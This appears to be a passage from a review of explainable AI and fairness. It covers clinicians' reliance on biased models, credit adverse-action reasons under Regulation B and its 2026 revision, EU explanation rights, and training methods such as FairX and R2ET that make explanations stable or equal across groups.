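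Careless overriding can make decisions look fairer. Suppose a model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and a user reverses one in five recommendations at random. The user then approves 60 − 12 + 8 = 56 men and 40 − 8 + 12 = 44 women. The gap falls from 20 points to 12, although the user has not recognised any biased decisions. Goyal and colleagues found that people working with the model consistently made fairer decisions than the model alone, but random disagreement could produce part of that difference. Studies of fairness therefore need to report correct and incorrect overrides for each group, as Schoeffer and colleagues do.

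### Explanations or validation in the clinic

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that current explanation methods cannot justify a decision about an individual patient. A heatmap shows only where in a lung the model found evidence, so the doctor has to interpret what it found there. They recommended thorough validation, testing a model's predictions against known outcomes both where it was developed and elsewhere. They also cautioned against requiring explanations for models in clinical use.

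US regulators have been more hopeful about explanations. Malcom and Smith report that guidance from the Food and Drug Administration calls for the logic of medical models to be transparent or explainable, so that clinicians can review it. The main reason, given by Jenna Wiens, a senior member of the vignette study's team, is that explanations could limit the harm from a biased model if they helped clinicians notice faulty reasoning. Validation cannot fully replace this check, because it measures how often a model is right for the patients in the test, and a doctor's next patient may be unlike any of them.

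The results of Jabbour and colleagues support the sceptics' view of heatmaps. A heatmap that highlights an irrelevant bone should be easier to recognise as a warning than one that highlights a patch of lung, but it still did not reliably protect clinicians. Validation would probably have exposed the same bias. If half of a hospital's patients over 80 with respiratory failure have pneumonia and the model predicts it for nearly all of them, comparing the predictions with the final diagnoses reveals the problem without a heatmap, provided somebody thinks to compare age groups. *An Exploratory Study* (2026), a small test of language models on urological images, recommends choosing the groups in advance, validating the model on the population it will serve and continuing to monitor it after deployment.

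The case against heatmaps does not apply to every kind of explanation. Jabbour and colleagues did not test a plain statement that the model predicts pneumonia for nearly everyone over 80. The lending experiment suggests it might help, since participants made more equal decisions after learning how the model treated women as a whole. A hospital would have to validate the model by age group before writing such a statement, so validation and this kind of explanation can work together.

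### From vignettes to daily practice

In the vignette study, half of the advice came from a biased model, and the clinicians saw advice for only a few cases. On a ward, they might use one model for months. They could learn where it fails or stop checking it because it is usually right, and a single session cannot show which is more likely. In practice, they could also examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague.

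The online participants were even further from practice, since they were not judges, recruiters or loan officers and had nothing at stake beyond a small payment. Goyal and colleagues point out that judging applicants one at a time, without seeing the whole pool, made it hard for participants to decide which women's refusals to reverse. A professional lender would have more experience, but also targets and rules that might discourage overriding the model.

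More realistic simulations remove only some of these limits. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), physicians interviewed a simulated patient by voice, and the researchers recorded whether the physicians adopted the assistant's wrong diagnoses. The cases were deliberately difficult, and the researchers measured the physicians' performance and their reliance on the assistant, but not patients' health.

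These experiments also test people who make decisions, not people who are refused a loan or receive a diagnosis. They therefore cannot show whether explanations meet Popoola and Sheppard's requirement that all groups can understand and use them equally well. To test this, researchers would have to give explanations to refused applicants from different groups and record who contests the decision, who changes something and who later succeeds.

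## Consumer lending and the legal duty to give reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, require a US lender that refuses a loan to give the applicant an adverse action notice stating the specific principal reasons. The lender must also give notice when it cuts an existing credit line. Lending is therefore a useful case for studying explanations that are compulsory and have to fit on a form.

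### From a score to four reasons

The official commentary on Regulation B requires the stated reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered. The lender must disclose a principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if it would puzzle the applicant. The commentary discourages listing more than four reasons, prescribes no method for finding them, and does not require the lender to explain how a factor counted against the applicant.

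*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) describes how lenders produce these notices. The lender first identifies the features that raised the applicant's predicted risk. It can read these directly from a simple points system, but it needs an attribution method for a neural network. It then translates the features into reason codes, such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Software usually does this, but the lender decides which features belong under which code. Broad codes are easier to read and reveal less to competitors.

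The lender also has to choose a baseline. The commentary allows a comparison with all applicants or with those who only just passed. In the loan example from the first section, an applicant with an income and savings of 1 scores 6. Suppose the cut-off is 9. Compared with the average applicant, income contributed +4 and savings +2, so there is no negative contribution to report as a reason. Now suppose applicants who only just pass have an average income of 1.25 and average savings of 1.5, which gives a score of 9. Compared with them, the Shapley values for the 3-point shortfall are −1.375 for income and −1.625 for savings, so low savings become the main reason.

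The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, stated in a 2022 circular that a lender has to give specific reasons however complicated its algorithm is. Blattner and colleagues note that the bureau also told lenders that use approximate explanations to validate their accuracy, without saying how. In a 2023 circular, the bureau added that a lender may not pick a reason from the official sample list unless it is the real one. The bureau's mass withdrawal of guidance in May 2025 does not appear to have included either circular. Withdrawing them would not end the duty to give reasons, which comes from ECOA and Regulation B.

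### Testing commercial tools on refused applicants

Blattner and colleagues tested whether commercial tools can do the first step. FinRegLab, a US research nonprofit, ran the study with professors at Stanford's business school. The Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, JPMorgan Chase and Flourish Ventures supported it. Seven vendors took part: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The funders and participants had an interest in the result. The published results do not name the vendors, so a lender cannot use them to choose one. The researchers also ran free versions of LIME and SHAP, which did about as well as the commercial tools.

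The data came from a national credit bureau and covered just over 600,000 people who applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. The researchers trained four models to predict serious default within two years. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 features, while a larger neural network and an XGBoost model used 652.

For each of 3,000 refused applicants, the tools named the four features most responsible for the refusal. To check these, the researchers first looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four features and tested whether the model would accept that person. If it would, something else must have mattered. They then moved the four features in a favourable direction and recorded how often this reversed the refusal. A good tool should produce few accepted applicants in the first test and many reversals in the second.

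| Source of the four features | Complex models: neighbours accepted | Complex models: refusals reversed | Logistic regression: neighbours accepted | Logistic regression: refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest increases in risk | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random choice | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

For the complex models, LIME was barely better than a random choice. Some tools ranked features by the absolute size of their attributions, a mistake a lender could make with one line of code. This ranking can put a feature that helped the applicant on a list of reasons for refusal. For one SHAP tool that used it, 24% of neighbours were accepted, compared with at most 6% for the SHAP tools that counted only increases in risk.

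Neither test shows that the reasons are faithful. A tool could pass the neighbour test by naming a feature that the model doesn't use but that is closely correlated with one it does, and the second test has the usual problem of giving the model unfamiliar inputs. The tests even rank the methods differently for the logistic regression. Blattner and colleagues had no known correct answer to compare the reasons with, and they claim only that some tools do better than random or closely correlated features.

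Even the best tool reversed only 15% of refusals by the complex models. Many of the refused applicants were far from the cut-off, and a model with 652 features gives each feature little weight. Four reasons can therefore all be true and still account for only a small part of the score.

### Different tools, different reasons

Two tools explaining the same refusal often identified different features. For the complex models, pairs of the better SHAP tools shared an average of 1.8 of their four features, and pairs of LIME tools shared 0.3. For the logistic regression, the figures were 2.4 and 1.1.

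Some of this disagreement disappears when the features are converted into reason codes, because the tools may name closely related features. One may name mortgage payments 30 days late and another those 60 days late. Blattner and colleagues report that grouping related features resolves most of the disagreement between good tools. Their detailed results support this only for the coarsest grouping, which sorts features into four kinds, such as mortgages and credit cards. With 14 categories based on the kind of information, agreement rose from 1.8 to just 2.3 out of four. Under the coarsest grouping, an applicant might be told only that the problem was "credit cards", which hardly counts as a specific reason.

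The study could not test real reason codes because the credit bureau required the researchers to hide some feature names from the companies. Its results therefore do not cover the notices that applicants receive.

### Reasons that do not show what to change

Regulation B does not require a notice to tell applicants how to get accepted next time, but many people hope that it will. Blattner and colleagues asked the companies for a realistic set of changes that would get each refused applicant accepted within a year, preferably no more than four. These are averages over the tools:

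| Model | Changes per applicant | Applicants accepted after the changes | Changes larger than any seen in a year of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Large neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

The most successful tool for the large neural network got 73% of applicants accepted, but it proposed an average of 538 changes per applicant. Nobody could make that many changes one by one, although a single action, such as paying off a credit card, would change many features at once. The researchers had not told the companies which features tend to move together, so the results may make recourse look harder than it is.

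For about a third of the applicants, the proposed changes did not involve any of the four features that the same company had named as reasons. The reasons explain why an applicant was refused, whereas the proposed changes are steps the applicant could take to be approved. For example, an old bankruptcy may be the main reason for a refusal, but the applicant cannot undo it.

### Explanations in fair-lending reviews

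US lenders have also used attribution methods to look for discrimination. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral practice that disproportionately hurt a protected group was unlawful unless it served a legitimate business need that no less discriminatory practice could reasonably meet. Lenders therefore wanted to know which features caused a disparity and whether they could replace those features.

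Blattner and colleagues measured the adverse impact ratio, which here is the acceptance rate of Black and Hispanic applicants divided by that of non-Hispanic White applicants. Lenders often aim for a ratio of at least 0.8. It was 0.66 for the logistic regression, 0.73 for XGBoost and 0.81 for the large neural network. These models had not been through the reviews a lender would carry out before using them.

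The companies named ten features they held responsible for the disparity. The researchers checked these by reweighting the data until a named feature had the same distribution in both groups. For XGBoost, this raised the ratio by an average of 0.12, compared with 0.04 for a random feature. SHAP-based tools that considered both a feature's importance to the model and its correlation with race beat the random choice 98% of the time, while tools that ignored importance did so 19% of the time.

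Reweighting also changes everything correlated with the named feature, so it does not isolate that feature's effect in the model. When the researchers instead changed only the ten named features, XGBoost's ratio at a fixed cut-off fell from 0.63 to 0.51 on average, and only 4% of the tools' answers improved it. A measure based on predicted risk instead of acceptances improved for most tools. The report's summary gives more prominence to the favourable results than to the fall in the ratio.

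Knowing which features drove the disparity did little to fix it. Two companies recommended retraining the models without some of those features, but doing so barely reduced the disparity and made the predictions considerably worse. Methods that searched automatically for models with a good balance of accuracy and equality did better, without needing a list of the features responsible.

### The end of disparate impact under Regulation B

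The legal reason for these reviews has since weakened. On 22 April 2026 the bureau issued a final rule, effective 21 July 2026, that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. The rule, set out in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, states that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the bureau adopted its proposal unchanged after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

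Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists two other main changes, to the rules on discouraging applicants and on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of the three changes is about the duty to give reasons. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the rule severely weakens the bureau's fair-lending enforcement.

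It is uncertain whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the statute, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, but in 2015 it allowed them under the Fair Housing Act. That act covers mortgages, so mortgage lenders still have a reason to look for disparities.

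The lender in the earlier example accepts everyone in district A and refuses everyone else, which produced a 50-point gap between two groups. Its notice can truthfully give the place of residence as the reason. Under the old rule, the gap could have started a disparate-impact case, and the lender would have had to justify using the district. On the bureau's current reading, ECOA would apply only if the lender treated people differently because of a protected characteristic, for instance by choosing the district as a stand-in for race. Explanations can still help detect such a proxy, but a disparity alone no longer breaches Regulation B.

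### What European law adds

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows them under a contract or with consent, people have the right to human intervention and to contest the outcome. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

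The court explained what Article 15 requires in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles *actually applied* to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues had proposed.

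The EU's AI Act adds two duties for high-risk systems, which include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires developers to give the organisations that use a system, but not applicants, enough information to interpret its output. Article 86 entitles a person significantly affected by a decision to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in it and of the decision's main elements, unless another EU law already gives them this right.

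The 2026 Omnibus, a law that amends the AI Act, postponed the high-risk duties, including Article 13. That article will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The starting date of Article 86 is less clear. It was originally 2 August 2026, and a delay limited to the chapter on high-risk requirements would not change it, because Article 86 is outside that chapter. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them are in the postponed chapter. A refused borrower has a safer claim under the GDPR, which the new timetable does not affect.

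These rules ask for different kinds of explanation:

| Rule | A true account of this decision? | Understandable? | Does it support a challenge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B notice | Yes, the principal reasons | Partly: few reasons, but not how they counted | Indirectly, for example by revealing an error in a credit report |
| GDPR Article 15 | Yes, the procedure and principles actually applied | Yes | Yes, it helps people to use Article 22 |
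| GDPR Article 22 | Not specified | Not specified | Yes, through human intervention and the right to contest |
| AI Act Article 13 | No, it concerns the system in general | To the organisation using the system | Not directly |
| AI Act Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements | Yes | It creates no separate right to contest |

### Short lists, trade secrets and missing data

A faithful account of a complex model would include the interactions between its inputs, but a brief list of reasons is too short to describe them. In the loan example, an extra unit of savings adds 3 points at an income of 1 and 5 points at an income of 2. A notice that lists "insufficient savings" and "insufficient income" is true but does not show that the effect of savings depends on income. Disclosing the whole formula would be faithful, but most applicants could not use it, and the Court of Justice has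 ruled it inadequate on its own. A counterfactual such as "You would have been accepted with savings of 2" takes the interaction into account without describing it, but is true only if income stays the same.

Secrecy also makes explanations hard to check. A US lender can satisfy Regulation B with reason codes and keep its model private, so the applicant cannot check whether the reasons are true. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice rejected a general exemption for trade secrets. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the applicant's right against the company's interest. The authority or court could then test the explanation, though the judgment does not specify which test to run. Applicants who tried to test explanations only by pooling their letters might need far more cases than they could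 collect, as Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved.

Limits on personal data make it harder to compare groups. Regulation B generally forbids lenders from asking about race outside mortgage lending, and the credit data in the FinRegLab study did not include it. The researchers inferred race from surnames and addresses, as lenders often do. Errors in this inference can hide a disparity. Suppose a lender accepts 70% of one group and 50% of another group of the same size, and the inference misclassifies 15% of each group as the other. If these errors are unrelated to the lender's decisions, the measured acceptance rates are 67% and 53%, a gap of 14 points instead of 20.

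Lenders also worry that using race to correct a model could count as unequal treatment, even when the aim is to reduce a disparity. In the EU, the GDPR restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion and health. The AI Act makes a narrow exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems, with strict safeguards. European lenders can test more easily for disparities by sex and age, because these are not among the GDPR's specially protected categories.

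### No legal test of faithfulness

Regulation B and the GDPR both require explanations to be true, but neither specifies how to measure this. They set no minimum score on any faithfulness test, no required number of repeated runs and no rule for when two explanation methods disagree. Article 13 of the AI Act requires developers to state a system's accuracy, but this covers only the accuracy of its output, and a model can predict defaults well while its explanations are wrong.

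Caraker and colleagues argue that Article 13 obliges developers to disclose that feature rankings can change when a model is retrained. They cite a clause about foreseeable circumstances, but it concerns the system's accuracy, robustness and security and does not mention explanations. A regulator could adopt their reading, but the text does not require it.

Regulation B's flexibility made sense for points systems, because anyone with the scorecard could check the reasons. With a complex model, a lender could switch from one good SHAP tool to another and change about half the features behind its notices, without changing the model or its decisions. Both sets of reasons might comply, because the commentary permits different methods. The closest safeguard is the 2022 circular's instruction to validate accuracy, but a lender could claim to have followed it by using any of the tests in the earlier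 sections, including one with settings chosen to favour its own tool.

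## Models and explanations designed to meet several requirements

Explanation tools can give conflicting explanations of a decision because they are separate from the model that made it. Some researchers therefore favour models that people can understand without any tool. Others keep the complex model and design the explanation method or the training to meet the competing requirements.

### Readable models instead of explained ones

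In 2019 Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read directly, such as decision trees, short lists of rules and points systems. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Crook, Schlüter and Speith, 2023) summarises her argument and disputes parts of it. Rudin considers post-hoc explanations unfaithful, incomplete and mostly unhelpful. She also expects readable models to be nearly as accurate as complex ones, because many models usually perform almost equally well on a task and she thinks at least one of them is typically simple.

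A points system is its own explanation, so the explanation cannot be unfaithful. But Caraker and colleagues showed that retraining can change the reasons for a prediction, because two equally good scorecards can weight correlated features differently.

In *GESD*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) studied fairness, but their results also provide some evidence on accuracy for tabular data. They compared a neural network with a logistic regression on four datasets. The AUROC was 0.72 for the network and 0.69 for the regression on credit data, 0.94 and 0.92 on pupils' results in Portuguese, and 0.91 and 0.93 on results in mathematics. The network had a clear lead only on recidivism data, with 0.99 against 0.93. Both models had been tuned or adjusted for fairness, so these scores do not measure the best that either type of model can do.

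For images and text, the evidence favours complex models. Crook and colleagues point out that engineers spent decades designing features by hand for these tasks, and that networks that learn their own features now perform far better. They infer that some tasks depend on patterns too complex for a readable model. Someone may still find a good readable model for these tasks, but this evidence makes Rudin's expectation unlikely to hold everywhere.

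Their defence of post-hoc explanations is weaker. It relies partly on Grad-CAM passing the weight-scrambling check, which shows only that a heatmap depends on the network's weights. The trade-off they consider plausible is also modest: for some real tasks, better performance requires a less explainable model. A lender with a few dozen recorded features should probably try a readable model first, but a hospital that analyses X-rays may not have a good readable model available.

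### What a concept bottleneck can hide

Concept-bottleneck networks are a compromise for such cases. The first part of the network predicts named concepts, such as "enlarged heart", and the second part computes the answer from the concept scores alone. If the second part is simple, a doctor can see which concepts led to the answer. But this explanation is faithful only if each score measures the concept it is named after.

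Suppose a lender's network scores the concept "stable income" from 0 to 1, and staff read any score above 0.5 as "yes". Among people with stable incomes, the network gives 0.9 to those who live in district A and 0.8 to everyone else. The second part of the network, which makes the loan decision, approves scores above 0.85. All these applicants get the explanation "stable income: yes", although the district decides who gets the loan. If the district helps to predict repayment, training can encourage the network to encode it in the score, because lowering a score from 0.9 to 0.8 hardly increases the error on the concept.

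Rounding each score to 0 or 1 before the second part uses it would block this route, but it would also lower accuracy if the named concepts leave out something important. Even with rounded scores, a network with many concepts could pass on information through the concepts it gets wrong. An engineer can test for such leakage by trying to predict district from the concept scores among people whose true concepts are identical.

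The survey by Popoola and Sheppard lists concept bottlenecks among the designs that can satisfy four of its five requirements for fair explanations. The lending example shows that using a concept bottleneck is not enough to ensure that those four requirements are met.

### When simplicity costs both accuracy and equity

Readable models often leave out features, so they treat different people as if they were the same. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that this has a drawback under certain conditions. In their setup, an institution ranks applicants and admits a share *r* of them. Each applicant has a true score that depends on their features but not on their group, and high scores are rarer in the disadvantaged group. A simple rule defines each category by fixing the values of some features and ignoring the rest, then gives everyone in the category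 its average score. At least one category must combine people with different true scores.

Let efficiency be the average true score of those admitted, and equity the share of them who come from the disadvantaged group. For every simple rule *g*, there is another rule *h* such that

$$\text{efficiency}_h(r)\ge\text{efficiency}_g(r),\qquad \text{equity}_h(r)\ge\text{equity}_g(r)$$

for every *r*, with both strictly better for at least one *r*.

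One of their examples is a college that stops considering admissions essays. Suppose 100 applicants with the same grades compete for 50 places. Applicants with strong essays have a true score of 8, and those with weak essays have a true score of 4. In the advantaged group, 40 of 60 applicants have strong essays, compared with 10 of 40 in the disadvantaged group. The college breaks ties at random.

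| Rule | Average score of those admitted | Share from the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore essays | 6.0 | 40% |
| First admit disadvantaged applicants with strong essays, then ignore essays | 6.2 | 47% |
| Ignore essays but use group membership | 6.7 | 0% |
| Use everyone's essay | 8.0 | 20% |

The second rule beats the first on both measures, as the theorem implies. The third rule illustrates another result in the paper. Without the essays, group membership becomes useful for prediction, because the average score is 6.7 in one group and 5 in the other. A college that wants the highest scores then has a reason to discriminate that it did not have when it read the essays. Kleinberg and Mullainathan draw a parallel with a field experiment in which racial disparities in callbacks increased after policies stopped employers from asking about criminal records.

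In the last row, using every essay gives the highest average score but halves the disadvantaged group's share, so a complex model is not necessarily fairer than a simple one. The theorem implies only that *some* more complex rule is better on both measures. In this example, that rule treats the same essay differently depending on the applicant's group, which may be illegal.

The theorem also does not cover every readable model. It excludes a points system that uses all the features, because such a system does not sort people into categories of this kind. A short decision tree does sort people this way, but it causes no harm if the features it omits do not affect the true score.

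### Choosing the balance between properties

Instead of simplifying the model, Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, let the user decide how much each property of an explanation matters. If $w_n$ is the explanation for input $x_n$, their method can minimise

$$\lambda_F\sum_n\|w_n-\nabla f(x_n)\|_2^2+\lambda_R\sum_{n,n'}S_{nn'}\|w_n-w_{n'}\|_2^2+\lambda_S\sum_{n,d,d'}\tilde S_{dd'}(w_{nd}-w_{nd'})^2+\lambda_C\sum_n\|w_n\|_1.$$

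The first term measures unfaithfulness as the distance from the gradient. The second penalises different explanations for similar inputs, where *S* measures how similar two inputs are. The third encourages smoothness by penalising different attributions to similar features, such as neighbouring pixels. The last penalises complexity by adding up the sizes of all the attributions.

The loan example shows what the weights do. One applicant has an income of 1 and average savings, written (1,0), and another has an income of 1 and savings of 1, written (1,1). All similarities between different applicants and between different features are 1. The faithfulness weight is 1 in every row, and weights not mentioned are zero. Each cell gives the attributions to income and savings.

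| Weights | Applicant (1,0) | Applicant (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness only | 3 and 3 | 5 and 3 |
| Robustness 0.25 | 3.5 and 3 | 4.5 and 3 |
| Robustness 1 | 3.8 and 3 | 4.2 and 3 |
| Smoothness 0.25 | 3 and 3 | 4.5 and 3.5 |
| Complexity 6 | 0 and 0 | 2 and 0 |

As the robustness weight grows, the two applicants' attributions to income approach 4, which is wrong for both. The complexity penalty removes savings from the second applicant's explanation, but it also reduces its attribution to income from 5 to 2 and leaves the first applicant with no explanation.

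Tadesse and colleagues note that all four properties can reach their best values together only if the model is linear. Even then, they may not. For the model 3*a* + *b*, the complexity penalty pulls the attributions 3 and 1 towards zero, and the smoothness penalty pulls them towards each other.

Existing methods such as SmoothGrad make such compromises implicitly. If developers published their weights, a regulator could at least see what they had given up. The right weights depend on the task. Tadesse and colleagues cite experiments in which people audited models better with faithful explanations, but answered "what if" questions better with robust ones. An applicant who wants the true reasons for a refusal has little use for an explanation that was made more robust by shifting it towards the reasons that apply to other people.

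### Training for a steady list of top features

Developers can also keep the explanation method unchanged and train a model whose explanations are more stable. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, do this with R2ET, a training method designed to keep the same features ranked highest when the input changes slightly. They focus on the highest-ranked features because the distance between two explanations is a poor guide to whether those features have changed. For one image, an altered heatmap shared only 36% of its top 50 pixels with the original, while another heatmap that was farther from the original by distance shared 92%.

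If $\phi_i$ is the gradient for feature *i*, with features numbered from the highest gradient to the lowest, R2ET minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{prediction}}-\lambda_1\,\mathbb E_x\Bigl[\sum_{i\le k}\sum_{j>k}(\phi_i-\phi_j)\Bigr]+\lambda_2\,\mathbb E_x\bigl[\|H(x)\|_2\bigr].$$

The middle term widens the gaps between the top *k* features and the others. *H* contains the rates at which the gradients change, so the last term keeps the gradients from changing quickly. Chen and colleagues prove that this training has the same effect as a form of adversarial training, which searches for the most damaging change to each input, but it needs much less computation.

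In the loan example, the gradient is 3 + 2*b* for income and 1 + 2*a* for savings, so savings become the top feature when *a* exceeds *b* by more than 1. If training reduced the interaction from 2*ab* to 0.5*ab*, this would happen only when *a* exceeded *b* by more than 4. The list would be steadier, and the gradients would still be exact for the new model. But if income really is worth more to people who have savings, the new model would predict repayment less well.

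Chen and colleagues report that their explanations are more robust to attack across several kinds of data and network, with no loss of model accuracy. Their networks may therefore have been flexible enough to become steadier without losing useful interactions. Showing that the explanations are also faithful to larger changes requires a removal test on the newly trained network, because robustness to attack is not evidence of such faithfulness.

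When two features carry the same information, the middle term rewards the model for relying mainly on one of them, even if there is no good reason to prefer it. The list may then stay the same under small changes in the input but put the other feature first after the next training run.

### Penalising different reasoning for different groups

Other training methods aim for equally good explanations across groups. In *Fairness and Explainability*, Zhao, Wang and Derr (2022) measure an explanation's quality by masking the most important feature and checking whether a correct prediction becomes wrong. They call the best *K* per cent of all explanations high-quality. One measure of fairness is the difference between groups in the share of their explanations that are high-quality, and the other is the difference in the average quality of those high-quality explanations.

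Both measures can miss a large gap in explanation quality between groups. Suppose two groups have ten people each, *K* is 50, and quality can range from 0 to 1. Five people in each group have explanations with a quality of 0.9. The other five have 0.8 in the first group and 0.1 in the second. Both measures are zero, although average quality is 0.85 in the first group and 0.5 in the second.

To reduce the gaps, Zhao and colleagues use a penalty to train the network to represent people from different groups similarly if they have the same true outcome, both before and after masking. They report that this also makes the predictions fairer, which is plausible because the part of the penalty that applies before masking is a common way to do that.

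Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, penalise differences in the attributions themselves. Their method, FairX, explains each person twice with Integrated Gradients. The two baselines, $b_0$ and $b_1$, are the average members of the two groups who have the same true outcome as that person. The method rescales both explanations to length 1 and penalises the distance between them:

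$$V(x)\propto\left\|\frac{\mathrm{IG}(x,b_0)}{\|\mathrm{IG}(x,b_0)\|}-\frac{\mathrm{IG}(x,b_1)}{\|\mathrm{IG}(x,b_1)\|}\right\|_2.$$

A further penalty reduces the gap in equalised odds, which is the difference between the groups' true-positive rates plus the difference between their false-positive rates. The table compares FairX with an ordinary network and with Reductions, an established method that targets only this gap. F1 measures accuracy by balancing missed cases against false alarms. Higher values are better for F1, and lower values are better in the other two columns.

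| Dataset | Method | F1 | Equalised-odds gap | Explanation disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Ordinary network | 0.830 | 0.333 | 0.190 |
| | Reductions | 0.825 | 0.160 | 0.213 |
| | FairX | 0.833 | 0.120 | 0.066 |
| Reoffending | Ordinary network | 0.967 | 0.023 | 0.193 |
| | Reductions | 0.959 | 0.031 | 0.190 |
| | FairX | 0.967 | 0.023 | 0.034 |
| Income | Ordinary network | 0.669 | 0.142 | 0.191 |
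| | Reductions | 0.627 | 0.061 | 0.245 |
| | FairX | 0.676 | 0.141 | 0.054 |
| Bank marketing | Ordinary network | 0.538 | 0.076 | 0.169 |
| | Reductions | 0.449 | 0.050 | 0.120 |
| | FairX | 0.534 | 0.062 | 0.057 |

FairX greatly reduces explanation disparity with little loss of accuracy, but its training objective includes that measure. On the income data, the disparity fell by 72% while the gap in outcomes stayed the same. The Reductions method more than halved that gap, but it lost accuracy and increased the disparity. A developer who wants equal error rates therefore can't rely on FairX's explanation penalty to achieve them.

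The reoffending results also need checking. An F1 of 0.967 is surprisingly high for a task on which the models of Dodge and colleagues were about 67% accurate, so one of the inputs may almost reveal the answer. The ordinary network's disparity was 0.193 in the main comparison but 0.030 in a second experiment on the same data. The second figure is lower than FairX's disparity in the main comparison, and in the second experiment FairX improved on it by only 24%.

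A more basic problem is that a discriminatory model can score perfectly on explanation disparity. One example is the earlier model that uses only the applicant's district. Whichever group's average is the baseline, the district receives all the attribution, and rescaling makes the two explanations identical, so the disparity is zero even though approval rates differ by 50 points. (The survey's formula for linear models would register the district, but it omits the rescaling.) Only the penalty on outcomes might detect this model.

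In *GESD*, Popoola and Sheppard instead compare how stable explanations are in each group. They average each person's SHAP and LIME attributions, measure how much the average changes when they add noise to some features and reset others, and take the difference between the groups as the stability gap. *MESD* (2026) extends this to combinations of protected attributes, such as race and sex together. Their optimisation method, FEU, searches for network settings that balance AUROC, the parity gap and the stability gap. The comparison below is with a logistic regression trained on reweighted records.

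| Dataset | AUROC: FEU | AUROC: regression | Parity gap: FEU | Parity gap: regression | Stability gap: FEU | Stability gap: regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Portuguese | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Mathematics | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Recidivism | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.007 |

The regression has a smaller parity gap than FEU on three datasets, and its stability gap is never larger. On mathematics results it is better on all three measures, even though FEU optimises all three directly. The study does not compare FEU with an ordinary network, so it cannot show how much FEU improved any of these measures.

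The stability gap also depends on the explanation method. For the FEU network on the recidivism data, the groups differed significantly in stability with LIME (*p* = 0.008) but not with SHAP (*p* = 0.25). LIME's random sampling adds to the measured instability, so some of the difference may come from LIME rather than the network.

### How much of the trilemma is proved

In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard claim that a model cannot have the best possible accuracy, fair outcomes and fair explanations at once. They describe this trilemma as structural in the summary but later call it an empirical finding.

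Some conflicts between requirements can be proved. In the example from the first section, 60 of 100 people in one group and 40 of 100 in the other would repay a loan. A lender that approves both groups at the same rate must make at least 20 wrong decisions out of 200, so its accuracy cannot exceed 90%. Researchers have also proved that several measures of fair outcomes conflict when groups differ in this way. But these results concern accuracy and outcomes, and do not depend on the explanations.

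For explanations, the survey relies on experiments in which models optimised for two of the goals usually failed on the third. This shows that the third goal needs attention of its own, but not that pursuing it makes one of the others worse, as it would if the goals conflicted. FairX had the best result on all three measures for the credit data, and according to its paper, the goals do not seem to conflict inherently. The survey also describes work on eight datasets by Wang, Huang and Yao, who found that models can be fair in both outcomes and explanations, in only one, or in neither.

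A model can sometimes be accurate, fair and faithfully explained all at once. Suppose income alone determines who repays a loan, and incomes are distributed identically in two groups of applicants. A lender that approves everyone with at least the income needed to repay makes no mistakes, approves both groups at the same rate and can give both the same faithful explanations. Anyone proving that these requirements conflict would therefore have to specify which differences between the groups cause the conflict.

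A method can also make explanations equal across groups by making them less faithful. Suppose a model subtracts 4 points per unit of debt for one group and 2 for the other. A method that reported −3 for everyone would give both groups the same explanation, but it would be wrong for both. Retraining the model to subtract 3 for everyone would make that explanation true, but it would also change people's scores, and it would lower accuracy if debt predicts default differently in the two groups.

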